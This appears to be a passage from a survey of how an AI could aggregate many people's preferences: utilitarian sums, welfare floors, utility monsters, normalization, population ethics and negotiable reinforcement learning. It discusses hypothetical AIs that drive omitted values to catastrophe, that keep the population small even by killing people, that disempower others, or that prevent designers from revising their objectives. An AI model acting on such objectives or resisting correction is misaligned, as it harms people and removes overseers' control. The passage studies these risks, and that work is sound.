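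Proposition 1 in the paper describes how to reach the optimum. A developer averages everyone's weights, uses the average as the model's parameters, and multiplies them by an increasingly large number. In the example, the average preference for A is 0.2. A model that used 0.2 directly would give A 55% of the time. Multiplying 0.2 by 10 would raise this to 88%, and multiplying it by 50 would raise it to more than 99.9%. A model that seems to compromise may therefore just not have optimized very far.

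The 40 people who lose on one query may win on others. If a different 40 lose each time, everybody wins 60% of the time and gains 0.1 per query on average. If the same 40 always lose, they lose 0.5 per query and the other 60 gain 0.5. The total is 10 per query in both cases, so a model that maximizes the sum has no reason to prefer the first case. Whether the optimum leaves anyone badly off depends on how strongly people's disagreements are correlated across queries.

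### Who loses in real data

Wojtowicz and colleagues used four datasets of people's choices between pairs of options, covering kidney allocation, the distribution of donated food, trolley problems and responses from language models. The last dataset, Community Alignment, contains over 200,000 judgements from more than 3,000 annotators in five countries, of whom 2,387 had answered enough questions to include. For this dataset, a language model converted each response into numbers, which the researchers reduced to 15 interpretable features. They estimated each person's weights from that person's choices and calculated how much welfare everyone would get from different models.

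On Community Alignment, welfare varied widely under the utilitarian optimum, and some annotators were worse off than if the model had answered at random. The spread grew as the researchers made people's choices more deterministic. In this dataset and the trolley problems, people often disagreed about whether a feature was good or bad. In the other two datasets, they mostly agreed on this but disagreed about how much each feature mattered, so fewer people were opposed to the majority.

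The researchers then required the optimal model to keep every individual at or above a minimum level of welfare, or floor. This eliminated the harmed tail of the distribution but lowered mean welfare, which fell further as the floor approached zero, the level of random answers. A small number of annotators accounted for most of this loss. When the researchers removed one of them from the data, everyone else did better.

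These results are calculated from estimated preferences, and nobody used the models. On choices the researchers had held back for testing, the estimates were right 88% of the time for kidneys, 75% for Community Alignment and only 60% for trolley problems, where guessing would be right half the time.

### A floor as extra weight

Theorem 4 in the paper shows that the best model under a set of floors also maximizes an ordinary weighted sum, in which each person's original weight w becomes w + η. The extra weight η is zero for anyone whose floor makes no difference, and it can be positive only for people who end up exactly at their floor. Raising a person's floor by a small amount lowers the original sum by η times that amount.

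In the 60 to 40 example, suppose the developers require that nobody loses more than 0.1 relative to a coin toss. The model can then give A at most 60% of the time, and the total falls from 10 to 2. The corresponding extra weight is 0.5 for each of the 40 people who prefer B, since 40 people with a weight of 1.5 balance 60 with a weight of 1. But with these weights, the sum is the same whether the model always gives A, always gives B or mixes them. A developer who used the new weights without the floor could get any of these models, so the weights alone do not guarantee the compromise.

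A floor can give one person a great deal of power. If 99 people prefer A and one prefers B, a model that always gives A achieves a total utility of 49. With a floor of zero, which allows nobody to do worse than under random answers, the model has to toss a coin, and the total falls to zero. The dissenter then has as much weight as the other 99 people combined. This resembles the veto that a fanatic has over Pareto improvements, and it helps to explain why a few annotators accounted for most of the lost utility in the experiment. Unlike the Pareto rule, though, a floor can be set below zero, so developers can allow small losses while ruling out large ones.

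The paper also considers a softer constraint, called public spirit, under which people accept a personal loss if it does enough good overall. Each person's constraint gives weight γ to average welfare and 1 − γ to that person's own welfare. The lone dissenter would accept A if γ were at least 0.51. In the 60 to 40 case, where A does much less good on balance, the 40 would accept it only if γ were at least 0.83.

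### Where linearity fails

All these results assume that utility is linear in the chosen features. This still allows nonlinear effects, because developers can add features such as the square of a patient's waiting time. Wojtowicz and colleagues tested the assumption by adding squared terms, which improved predictions of people's choices only for kidneys. Treating utilities as linear in that case lost about 1% of welfare. The largest loss in any dataset was 4%.

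The framework also adds up welfare across queries, so a person's tenth loss counts the same as their first. This second kind of linearity, which the test does not address, matters more for whether the model compromises. No choice of features can change it, because features describe one option at a time. Suppose instead that each person's utility is the square root of the share of queries on which they get their way. In the 60 to 40 example, the sum would then be largest if the model gave A about 69% of the time. An AI that maximizes a sum may therefore compromise if it accounts for how people feel about losing repeatedly.

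The results also depend on which features the developers include. Wojtowicz and colleagues acknowledge that if the features leave out something people care about, their guarantees hold only for an approximation of people's preferences. Developers also have to know, at least roughly, which queries the model will face.

### Sums that leave something out

Omitting something a person cares about from an AI's objective can do a lot of damage. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a person who cares about several attributes of the world and a robot whose objective includes only some of them. More of any attribute is better for the person, but each attribute uses up limited resources and has a minimum below which it can't fall.

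One example is a content recommendation system. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and the true utility is the sum of the four. The squares of the four amounts can add up to at most 100. The designers find diversity and well-being hard to measure, so they tell the system to maximize only revenue and engagement.

Suppose there are 5 units of each of the four attributes, which uses the whole budget (4 × 5² = 100) and gives the highest possible true total, 20. If no attribute can fall below 0, the system maximizes its objective by reducing diversity and well-being to 0 and raising the other two attributes to √50, or about 7.07. The sum of those two rises from 10 to 14.1, while the true total falls from 20 to 14.1.

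Theorem 1 in this paper generalizes the example. If the robot's objective increases with every attribute it includes, and the world settles into a final state, then every attribute that the objective omits ends up at its minimum. The proof is by contradiction. If an omitted attribute were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute that the objective includes. This would increase the robot's score, so the world could not have been in its final state.

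The robot continues even when the exchange is very bad. With 7 units each of revenue and engagement and 1 unit each of diversity and well-being, it can still raise its score by 0.14 by eliminating the last two units. The model also covers the earlier case of Carla, because the attributes can be the welfare of different people. The AI then reduces the welfare of anyone the sum omits to the lowest level it can, provided that their welfare uses resources that would benefit someone else.

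An attribute can reach its minimum without causing a disaster. In the example, the designers still have 14.1 of their original 20. Theorem 2 gives two conditions under which the loss has no limit. The first is that the world can't change very far in any direction without becoming either impossible or bad, which tends to be true if each attribute has diminishing returns or takes more and more resources to increase. The second is that at least one omitted attribute can fall low enough.

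For example, suppose each attribute contributes 1 − e^(−s) to the true utility, where s is its amount, and the four amounts add up to at most 20. At 5 units each, the true utility is almost 4. If the two omitted attributes can fall to 0, the true utility drops to 2. If they can fall to −5, as community well-being might if indifference turned into hostility, it drops to about −293. The robot's own score hardly rises, because revenue and engagement were already contributing almost as much as they could.

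### Remedies and later work

One of two remedies Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider is a robot that keeps every omitted attribute exactly as it is, so that any gain in its objective is a real gain. Starting from 1 unit of revenue, 7 of engagement and 5 of each of the other two attributes, the robot would bring revenue and engagement to 5 each, raising the true total from 18 to 20. But designers who can't list everything they care about also can't easily tell the robot what to leave alone.

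The other remedy is to revise the objective regularly. In the worst case this achieves nothing, because a robot could do great damage before the first revision, so the only safe instruction is to switch it off at once. Revision works better if the robot never wastes resources. The designers can then tell it to increase whichever attributes currently add the most utility for the resources they use. This is guaranteed to help for a while, but the designers have to change the objective before the world has changed too much. Combining both remedies leads to the best possible state. At each step, the robot trades off only the attributes that currently add the most and the least, and leaves the rest alone. This requires that the designers can judge how much each attribute matters and that the robot doesn't prevent them from changing its objective.

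An objective that mentions everything can still fail if it values something wrongly. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses an agent that can stay at an instrumental goal, which is useful only as a means, or go on to a terminal goal worth 100. After reaching the terminal goal, it must spend a long time in an ordinary state. If the objective mistakenly gives the agent 5 for each moment at the instrumental goal, the agent scores highest by staying there forever. A welfare criterion could have the same flaw if it counted people's money as well as what they do with it.

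*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) addresses the criticism that the original model covers only objectives that ignore some attributes entirely. It shows that an objective can be catastrophic even if it responds to every attribute. In one example, an AI controls two railway switches and agrees with people about the value of three of the four possible settings. It gives its highest value to the fourth, in which two trains crash, so it causes the crash. With 20 switches there are about a million settings, and one such error would still be enough to cause a crash. The paper shows that this kind of error is possible, but it does not show that training is likely to produce one, and most errors would not make the AI rank the worst outcome highest.

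In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) make the stronger claim that, under conditions they specify, almost any fixed objective that scores outcomes leads a sufficiently capable AI to catastrophe unless its designers supply an impractically large amount of information about what they want. Random behaviour is safe under these conditions. For example, a robot with an untrained controller falls over, but a superintelligent robot with an arbitrary goal rearranges the world to suit it. The result covers objectives learned from human feedback as well as hand-written ones, so it would also apply to an estimate of everyone's summed utility.

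Marklund and colleagues conclude that designers who use such an objective have to limit the AI's capabilities, and prove that the right limit makes outcomes valuable as well as safe. Suppose, for example, that the recommendation system starts with little revenue and engagement but a lot of diversity and well-being.

| Revenue and engagement (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Score on the system's objective | True total |
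|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

A system too weak to get beyond a score of 10 would do as much good as possible, and a stronger one would do more harm than good. But the system's own score rises all the way down the table, so the designers can't use it to decide where to set the limit.

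## Who gains most weight in a sum of utilities

An AI can add Ann's utility to Ben's only if it measures both in the same unit, and their preferences don't supply one. Tripling every number in Ben's utility function leaves his preferences unchanged, but he then gains 3 from each unit of the good instead of 1, while Ann still gains 2. The largest sum now comes from giving all 100 units to Ben instead of Ann. Choosing the unit for a person's utility amounts to choosing that person's weight in the sum, which Harsanyi's theorem leaves open.

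Developers could try to estimate how much welfare each person gets, but then someone with an unusually large capacity for welfare may receive everything. Developers could instead rescale everyone's utility function by the same rule, but in that case someone whose preferences have an unusual shape may receive everything.

A similar problem already arises when developers train a language model on several rewards at once. Montero, Jurczyk and Dhingra observe in *RVPO* that if training averages the rewards, a very high score on one objective can offset a critical failure on another, such as safety.

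### Utility monsters

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick objected to utilitarianism by imagining "utility monsters", who gain far more from other people's sacrifices than those people lose. A utilitarian would apparently have to sacrifice everyone to such a monster.

How much the monster takes depends on how quickly its returns diminish, and *A Bestiary of Utility Monsters* (Barta, 2021) classifies monsters on this basis. The worst kind gains more from every unit than anyone else would, so nobody else gets anything. A milder kind gains a constant amount, say 5 per unit, while other people have diminishing returns. If Ben's utility from b units is 20√b, his next unit is worth about 10/√b, which is more than 5 until he has 4 units. An AI that maximizes the sum therefore gives Ben 4 units and the monster the rest, whether there are 100 units to distribute or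 a million.

Ben does better if the monster's returns diminish too. If the monster's utility from m units is 100√m, the sum is largest when it has 25 times as much as Ben. Ben then gets 3.8 of the 100 units, and he gets more as the total grows.

Barta accepts some of this inequality, since a dying patient has a stronger claim to treatment than someone with a minor injury, but would reject utility functions that increase without limit. Such functions would oblige people to supply infinite goods, and nobody can have a duty to do the impossible. This reply doesn't help Ben much. A monster whose utility stopped rising after a million units would demand only a finite amount, but an AI with 100 units would still give it 96 of them.

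### Digital minds

The philosopher Derek Parfit wrote in 1984 that it is hard to imagine a life millions of times as worth living as the best human lives, but easy to imagine a population millions of times as large. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, argue that AI could make both possible. They assume that a suitably designed AI could be conscious, and describe nine ways digital minds could turn resources into well-being far more efficiently than people do. They call a mind that does this a "super-beneficiary".

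Several of these ways concern resources and speed. Software can copy itself as fast as someone can supply the hardware. If the energy that sustains one person for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, it would provide 120 times as much life. A digital mind might also think thousands of times faster than a person, and so experience thousands of years in one calendar year, though the extra speed would require more hardware.

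Other ways concern what the minds feel and want. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that evolution made the worst pains more intense than the best pleasures, because an animal can lose all its future offspring within moments in a fire but can't gain nearly as much from one meal. Engineers could design minds without this imbalance. They could also give minds preferences that are trivially easy to satisfy, such as a wish for at least fourteen stars to exist.

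The size of the minds also matters. If welfare rises more slowly than the resources minds need as they get larger, total welfare is greatest with vast numbers of tiny minds, but if it rises faster, a few giant minds are best. Human-sized minds would be the most efficient only by coincidence, so an AI that maximized total welfare would probably choose one extreme or the other.

Shulman and Bostrom conclude that, from a simple utilitarian perspective, people should hand over all resources to super-beneficiaries and let humanity perish once it is no longer useful. They don't recommend this, and they compare it with a compromise that gives digital minds 99.99% of resources and people 0.01%. Measured by total welfare, the compromise is about 99.99% as good as giving digital minds everything. For people, it may be over 90% as good as keeping everything, because digital minds would make the world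 much richer.

An AI that maximized the sum would still reject the compromise, since it could raise the total slightly by taking the last 0.01%. People would need a share that the AI could not trade away, and that guarantee would have to hold as the digital population grew. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that a mind that copies itself might have to share its vote with its copies, or get a permit or post a bond before reproducing. They also consider designing digital minds to support the arrangement, but ask whether it would be wrong to engineer their consent.

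The philosopher Nicholas Agar argued in 2010 that people have reason not to create beings with stronger claims than their own. Shulman and Bostrom reply that one could defend this by holding that morality concerns only people who already exist, but then nobody would have a moral reason to limit climate change for the sake of future generations. They find it more plausible to give existing people some extra weight.

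*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, a forum post, objects that the paper conflates two cases: a single mind that gets more out of resources than any person could, and ordinary minds that outweigh people because there are so many of them. A sum of utilities treats these cases alike, but they need different safeguards. A limit on each individual's weight would restrain the single mind but not a million copies of an ordinary one, while a limit on copying would do the opposite.

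### Range and variance normalization

Rescaling everyone's utilities by a common rule is one way to limit an individual's weight. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* (MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord, 2020) compares several such rules. It mainly discusses a person who is unsure which moral theory is right and wants to give each theory an "equal say", but the mathematics is the same for an AI that adds up different people's utilities.

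Range normalization gives each person's best option a utility of 1 and their worst a utility of 0. Variance normalization rescales utilities so that everyone's have the same variance across the options, which is the average squared distance from a person's mean utility.

MacAskill and colleagues object that range normalization gives too much weight to anyone who sorts options into just two categories. In their example, someone can save her family by lying to a murderer, but is undecided between an absolute ban on lying and a form of utilitarianism whose scale runs from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives. Suppose instead that Dana holds the first view and Ed holds the second. Dana thinks nothing is worse than a lie, so a lie lowers her utility by the full range of 1. If the lie saves five people, and each life saved counts as one step, it raises Ed's utility by 5 of the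 20 billion steps on his scale. Dana's loss therefore equals the combined gain of 4 billion people like Ed.

The first of two main arguments for variance normalization starts from indifference. Someone who finds all options equally good has no influence on which option has the highest sum, so a person's influence can be measured by how far their utilities are from indifference. Suppose Ann rates two options at −4 and 1, and Ben rates them at 3 and 4. Each person's utilities are a point on a graph with one option on each axis, and the points where both options have the same utility form a diagonal line. Ann's point is five times as far from this line as Ben's, and her standard deviation is also five times as large (2.5 against 0.5). Rescaling their utilities to make the distances equal therefore makes the variances equal.

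This argument depends on using straight-line distance. If distance is instead the largest deviation on any option, the same argument supports range normalization. If distance is the sum of the absolute deviations, the argument supports equalizing the mean absolute deviation around the median (MADAM).

The second argument borrows the idea of voting power. Suppose an AI gives Ann's preferences slightly more weight without knowing what everyone else wants. Her voting power is how much this improves the AI's choice, on average, by her own standards. MacAskill and colleagues prove that only variance normalization makes this improvement the same for everyone. If voting power is instead the chance that the extra weight changes the choice, regardless of how much Ann cares, the argument favours equalizing the mean absolute difference (MD) between pairs of options.

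MacAskill and colleagues tentatively conclude that variance normalization is best, because it is the only rule that both arguments can support. But *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, a forum post by someone who worked with them, reports that they found no clearly best rule.

### Bob's single option

In *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* (January 2025), Cederborg objects to variance normalization. In the example, a powerful AI rescales the utilities of billions of people to the same variance and maximizes the sum. One of them assigns maximum utility to exactly one option and minimum utility to every other. For instance, this person may care only that the AI hands control to one particular successor. Cederborg argues that the AI would choose this person's option even if billions of people thought it was the worst possible.

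If there are N options, and Bob's utility is 1 for his favourite and 0 for the rest, his mean utility is 1/N and his variance is (1/N)(1 − 1/N). When N is large, his standard deviation is about 1/√N, so the AI has to multiply his utilities by about √N to bring it to 1. This makes his range about √N. Someone who finds half the options good and half bad has a standard deviation of ½ before rescaling and a range of 2 afterwards. Bob therefore outweighs about √N/2 such people, or 5 billion if there are 10²⁰ options.

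A real AI would have far more options. Cederborg mentions successor AIs that act on votes from delegates, one for each person, with each delegate having from 0 to 10²⁰ votes. Varying the votes of just two delegates gives about 10⁴⁰ designs, which would let Bob outweigh 5 × 10¹⁹ people.

Cederborg adds that MADAM and MD have the same flaw. They make it worse because they don't square the deviations, and squaring gives Bob's one large deviation more influence on the measured spread. The table assumes 10²⁰ options.

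| Normalization | Bob's range | Range of someone who likes half the options | People Bob outweighs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range | 1 | 1 | 1 (a tie) |
| Variance | 10¹⁰ | 2 | 5 × 10⁹ |
| MD | 5 × 10¹⁹ | 2 | 2.5 × 10¹⁹ |
| MADAM | 10²⁰ | 2 | 5 × 10¹⁹ |

For these figures to hold, Bob must be almost perfectly indifferent among all the other options. Suppose instead that his utilities for them vary a little, with a standard deviation of a thousandth of the gap between them and his favourite. The AI then multiplies his utilities by at most about 1,000, however many options there are, and he outweighs 500 people. For him to outweigh 8 billion, the standard deviation could be only about one 16-billionth of the gap. He would then hardly care whether he spent his life in comfort or under torture if he couldn't have his favourite.

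Few people, if any, have preferences as extreme as Bob's, but the objection holds if even one person among billions does. Someone with milder preferences who got 500 times the usual weight would still be a problem. Anyone who can misreport their preferences also has a reason to claim ones like Bob's.

The result also depends on how one counts the options. MacAskill and colleagues weight each option by its prior probability, which is the probability a decision-maker would assign to it before learning anything about the world. If Bob's favourite has a small prior probability p, he outweighs about 1/(2√p) people. This is 5 billion people if p is one in 10²⁰, but only 5 if p is 1%, as it would be if the AI sorted its options into 100 equally weighted categories.

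However, the AI would then need another way to choose within the winning category, and whoever drew up the categories could change people's influence. Splitting an option that Bob considers worthless into many near-identical ones increases his weight, while splitting his favourite into versions that he likes equally reduces it. The forum post *intertheoretic utility comparison examples* tests normalizations for "cloning indifference", among other properties. Range normalization has this property, because duplicating an option doesn't change anyone's highest or lowest utility, but variance normalization lacks it.

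Cederborg replies that the method of counting successor AIs doesn't matter, because an ordinary person would find many of them nearly ideal and many others nearly as bad as possible, while Bob would find only one of them any good. This argument is convincing if the AI distinguishes options finely and gives them similar weights. It doesn't apply if the AI uses coarse categories, or a prior that happens to give Bob's favourite a high probability.

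Range normalization stops Bob, since any two people who prefer the same alternative and consider his option the worst can outweigh him. But it also brings back Dana's advantage over 4 billion people.

An AI could instead set everyone's standard deviation to 1 and then cap everyone's range. With a cap of 10, Bob would outweigh five people who like half the options. Nobody with a standard deviation of 1 has a range below 2, so a cap of 2 would give everyone the same range. A cap is thus a compromise between equalizing variances and equalizing ranges, and raising it favours people like Bob over people like Dana.

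Shulman and Bostrom have other reservations about giving everyone an equal say. Such a rule might give a digital thermostat as much weight as a psychologically complex mind, and it ignores the emotions people usually use to judge how strong a desire is. It also gives powerful agents no more weight than weak ones, so the powerful may see no reason to cooperate. And since a cap applies to each individual, a mind can still multiply its influence by making copies of itself.

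### Creating and removing people

Besides deciding how much each person counts, an AI that can affect births and deaths influences how many people there are. Maximizing the sum of their utilities and maximizing the average then lead to opposite extremes.

Suppose an AI has 100 units of a good and can choose how many people share it equally. A person with c units has a utility of √c − 0.1, so their life is worth living if they have more than 0.01 units.

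| | People | Units each | Utility each | Total utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100 | 1 | 0.9 | 90 |
| Largest total | 2,500 | 0.04 | 0.1 | 250 |
| Largest average | 1 | 100 | 9.9 | 9.9 |

An AI that maximizes the total creates 2,400 people and reduces everyone's utility from 0.9 to 0.1. If people needed less to have a life worth living, so that utility was √c − 0.01, the total would be highest with 250,000 people at a utility of 0.01 each. This is an example of what Parfit called the repugnant conclusion, that for any population of very happy people, a much larger one whose lives are barely worth living is better.

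For an AI that maximizes average utility, the best population is one person. Even if people didn't compete for resources, it could raise the average by removing anyone whose utility is below it. It may also choose to add one person who suffers rather than many who are happy. If 100 people have a utility of 10 each, adding another 100 with a utility of 5 lowers the average to 7.5. Adding one person who suffers terribly, with a utility of −100, lowers it only to 8.9.

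Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, apply these criteria to an AI that has taken control of the economy. ("P(doom)" is the probability that AI causes a catastrophe such as human extinction.) They note that an AI that maximized average utility at each moment would have an incentive to keep the population small, by means that could range from birth control to killing people. Averaging over everyone who ever lives would weaken the incentive to kill, because the average would also count the years that the victims lost.

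They also consider an AI that maximizes only the consumption of the worst-off person. With a fixed population, it would redistribute until everyone consumed the same amount. By contrast, their average criterion depends only on the volume of consumption, not on who gets it.

A general formula in the paper covers all three criteria. One parameter, μ, sets the aversion to unequal consumption, and another, ν, sets how much the number of people counts. Suppose the AI in the 100-unit example maximizes average utility multiplied by the number of people raised to the power ν. This is average utility when ν is 0 and total utility when ν is 1. Intermediate values allow a compromise, but the best population is very sensitive to them, rising from 1 person at ν = 0.5 to about 83 at 0.55, 278 at 0.6 and 1,111 at 0.75.

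If the population grows, the choice between total and average utility also affects how much weight the AI gives the future. With a discount rate of 2% a year, an AI that maximizes average utility gives welfare a century from now about 14% of the weight of present welfare. If the population grows by 1% a year, an AI that maximizes total utility gives it about 37%, because more people will be alive then.

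### How much extinction risk to accept

Growiec and Prettner then ask how much risk of extinction a benevolent planner would accept in return for faster growth. The answer depends on whether utility has an upper limit. They use a standard utility function in which a parameter θ measures risk aversion. If θ is 1, utility is the logarithm of consumption and has no upper limit. If θ is above 1, utility approaches a limit as consumption grows. With θ = 2, for example, it is 1 − 1/C, where C is consumption as a multiple of the subsistence level, so it never reaches 1. Extinction has a utility of zero.

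Suppose consumption is 10 times the subsistence level, and an AI could either multiply it by 1,000 or cause extinction. With θ = 2, present utility is 0.9, so the planner accepts a risk of extinction of up to about 10%. With logarithmic utility, the planner accepts a risk of up to 75%. If the AI could multiply consumption by a million, the limit would still be about 10% with θ = 2, but it would rise to 86% with logarithmic utility. Without an upper limit on utility, a sufficiently rich future can justify almost any risk to the people alive today, much as a utility monster can justify almost any sacrifice.

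Growiec and Prettner prefer values of θ above 1, which most empirical estimates support. They find that a planner with such preferences would pay a great deal to reduce the risk, and might choose not to develop the AI if the risk could not be eliminated. But they warn that people's willingness to accept fluctuations in their own consumption may be a poor guide to how much extinction risk humanity should accept. A few political leaders or company heads who are unusually willing to take risks may also end up making the decision.

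### Impossibility theorems and uncertain objectives

Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, argues that we can't avoid the extremes of total and average utility by finding a better formula, because the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius has proved that no complete ranking of populations satisfies several principles at once that most people find compelling. One of his theorems uses four such principles, and its proof starts with a perfectly equal, very happy population, for example 1,000 people with a utility of 100 each.

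1. Raising everyone's utility and adding people whose lives are worth living doesn't make a population worse. So it is no worse to have 1,000 people at 101 and a large number of extra people at 1.
2. If there are enough extra people, it is at least as good for everyone to have an equal, slightly higher utility than theirs, say 2.
3. If the number of people stays the same, an equal population in which everyone is happier is better. So it is better still for everyone to have 3.
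4. At least one very happy population is at least as good as any population whose lives are barely worth living. If the original 1,000 people are such a population, they are at least as good as the large population at 3.

The first three steps imply that the population at 3 is better than the original one, but the fourth implies that it isn't. Any AI that ranks all populations consistently must therefore violate at least one of the principles.

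A weighted mixture of total and average utility doesn't avoid the problem. Suppose an AI adds total utility to 100 times average utility. For 100 people with a utility of 0.9 each, both terms equal 90. For a million such people, the total is 900,000, while the average term is still 90 and hardly affects the AI's choices. Eckersley argues that learning the objective from human feedback doesn't help either if the result is still a complete ranking. Giving up one principle would avoid the contradiction, but Eckersley considers this irresponsible when people don't agree on which one. The problem may also arise in existing systems, such as software that allocates doctors' time and so affects how long people live and whether they have children.

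Eckersley proposes that AI systems in high-stakes settings should have uncertain objectives. One version lets the AI treat some pairs of outcomes as incomparable. At least two steps in the cycle must then be uncertain, because if only one were, the others would determine it. The other version assigns probabilities to the comparisons. Since at least one step must be wrong, the probabilities of error add up to at least 1, so in a cycle of n steps, at least one step is wrong with probability 1/n or more. For the four principles, that minimum is 25%.

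Eckersley suggests that an AI with an uncertain objective could do nothing, ask a person, choose at random or look for an action that is clearly better. It could also take the action most likely to be best if that action leads the next by some margin, and otherwise ask for supervision. None of these options is ideal, and an AI that treated many outcomes as incomparable could end up as paralysed as one restricted to Pareto improvements. But Eckersley conjectures, though neither part has been proved, that powerful AI systems with uncertain objectives will not try to disempower others unless those others threaten a wide range of objectives, whereas systems with certain and open-ended objectives almost always will.

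If an AI's decision rule weights total and average utility by how likely each is to be the right criterion, then adds them, it again has a complete ranking, so the theorem applies. The AI also needs a common scale for the two criteria. MacAskill and colleagues show that if it treats them as equally important in a world with one person, total utility decides almost every choice in a world of billions, even when the AI thinks average utility is much more likely to be correct. If it instead treats them as equally important in a world with 10¹⁰⁰ people, average utility decides almost every choice.

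## A shared AI whose owners hold different beliefs

Harsanyi's argument for maximizing a weighted sum of utilities doesn't cover people who build an AI together but disagree about the facts. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, proved that an AI with fixed weights can then leave both owners expecting less than they would from a different policy. An AI that is Pareto optimal by the owners' own estimates shifts control toward whichever owner makes better predictions.

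Critch was thinking of two nations that must choose between sharing a powerful AI and racing to build separate ones. The better a shared AI looks to each nation in advance, the more likely they are to share.

### Betting on the colour of a cake

In Critch's main example, Ann and Ben own a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each gets a utility of 30 from a whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Neither cares what colour the cake is, but Ann is 90% sure it will look red to the robot, and Ben is 90% sure it will look green.

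If the robot cuts the cake in half, each gets a utility of 20. They could instead tell it to give the whole cake to Ann if the cake looks red and to Ben if it looks green. Each is 90% sure of getting the cake, so each expects 27.

A robot that looks at the cake and then maximizes a fixed weighted sum can't carry out this plan. The colour doesn't affect anyone's utility, so it doesn't affect the sum. If Ann has more than two thirds of the weight, she gets the whole cake whatever its colour. If she has less than one third, Ben gets it all, and in between they share it. At exactly one third or two thirds, two of these options tie. The robot could break the tie by colour, but one owner would still expect no more than 20.

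### The weight-shifting theorem

Before the AI acts, each owner judges a plan by its expected utility under their own beliefs. Critch calls a plan Pareto optimal if no other plan is better for both. If the AI can choose between plans by lottery, the possible pairs of expected utilities form a convex set, and a plan is Pareto optimal exactly when it maximizes w₁E₁[U₁] + w₂E₂[U₂] for some weights w₁ and w₂. Here U₁ and U₂ are Ann's and Ben's utilities, and E₁ and E₂ are averages under their respective probabilities.

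To find Ann's expected utility, one takes each thing the AI might observe, multiplies the probability she gives it by the utility she expects afterwards, and adds up the results. Once the AI has observed o, it can therefore affect only this part of the total:

w₁P₁(o)E₁[U₁ | o] + w₂P₂(o)E₂[U₂ | o]

Here P₁(o) is the probability Ann assigned to o, given what the AI has done. According to Critch's Theorem 8, a plan is Pareto optimal if and only if, for some pair of starting weights, it maximizes this expression at every step. The AI estimates each owner's utility using that owner's beliefs, and multiplies each owner's weight by the probability they assigned to what has happened. If the owners agree on all probabilities, the two factors are always equal, so maximizing this expression is the same as maximizing Harsanyi's sum with fixed weights.

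When the robot sees a red cake, it multiplies Ann's weight by 0.9 and Ben's by 0.1. If they started with equal weights, Ann has 90% of the total weight, more than the two thirds she needs to get the whole cake. If each had been only 60% sure of the colour they expected, a red cake would have left her with 60% of the weight, and the robot would have cut the cake in half. Both would have wanted this, since a 60% chance of a whole cake is worth 18 and a certain half is worth 20.

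The weights change as probabilities do under Bayes' rule. The AI acts as if it were unsure whether Ann's beliefs are true and her utility function is the right one to maximize, or Ben's beliefs are true and his is. Evidence about the facts then also counts as evidence about whose wishes matter. Critch points out that this connection is a fiction that comes from the mathematics, and that philosophers often consider it a mistake to mix "is" and "ought" this way.

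The theorem doesn't determine what the starting weights should be. Even giving Ann all the weight is Pareto optimal. The theorem also assumes that the owners know each other's beliefs and still disagree.

### Ten heads in a row

Suppose Ann thinks a coin lands heads with probability 0.7, Ben thinks the probability is 0.5, and they start with equal weights. Each head multiplies Ann's weight relative to Ben's by 0.7/0.5, or 1.4, and each tail multiplies it by 0.3/0.5, or 0.6. After ten heads in a row the ratio is about 29 to 1, which gives Ann 97% of the weight. After twenty it is about 837 to 1, and she has 99.9%. In any later conflict, Ben gets his way only if he would gain more than about 837 times as much as Ann would lose.

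Ann doesn't have to be right. If the coin has two heads, both owners are wrong, but Ben is further from the truth. Ben may not feel that he has lost fairly. If he is certain the coin is fair, he will regard ten heads as a 1 in 1,024 fluke.

How much this matters depends on the owners' utility functions. The table shows what happens if the AI watches ten tosses and then divides 100 units of a good. In the third column, each owner's utility is the number of units they get, and in the fourth it is the logarithm of that number.

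| Heads | Ann's weight | Ann's units (linear utility) | Ann's units (logarithmic utility) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 29% | 0 | 29 |
| 6 | 49% | 0 | 49 |
| 7 | 69% | 100 | 69 |
| 10 | 97% | 100 | 97 |

The AI divides the good in proportion to the weights if utility is logarithmic, but if utility is linear, a seventh head moves all 100 units from Ben to Ann. Both still like the linear version before the flips. Ann thinks there is a 65% chance of seven or more heads, so she expects 65 units. Ben thinks there is an 83% chance of six or fewer, so he expects 83. Their expectations add up to 148 units, although there are only 100 to divide.

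Weight shifts less if the owners allow that they might be wrong. Suppose Ben gives a 10% chance to Ann's view of the coin and 90% to his own. Whatever sequence of tosses occurs, he gave it at least a tenth of the probability that Ann did, so her weight can never exceed 10/11, or about 91%. An owner who is certain that something can't happen loses all influence the first time it does.

### A robot on a frozen lake

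*Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* (Desai, Critch and Russell, 2018) reports both patterns in simulations using FrozenLake, a simple program in which a robot moves around a grid. One owner wanted the robot to reach goal 1 and believed that every move would work as intended. The other wanted it to reach goal 2 and believed that each move had a 0.2 probability of failing and sliding the robot to a neighbouring square. The researchers computed the robot's policy with a standard planning algorithm, using a sample of 331 belief states.

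In a world where moves always worked, the robot set off towards goal 2, but each successful move multiplied the first owner's relative weight by 1/0.8. After eight successes this weight had grown about sixfold, and at the ninth frame the robot turned towards goal 1. In a slippery world, the robot slipped on its first move. The first owner had thought this impossible, so that owner's weight dropped to zero and the robot went to goal 2.

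Desai and colleagues also asked when the losing owner would realize what was happening, since that owner may then be tempted to stop cooperating. From each point on the robot's path, they simulated the rest of the journey 100 times, assuming the loser's beliefs were true. The second owner's expected reward stayed high until the ninth frame and then fell sharply, while the first owner's collapsed after the first slip. Critch and Russell (2017) likewise note in *Servant of Many Masters* that a contract with built-in bets helps only if the parties still uphold it after the bets are settled.

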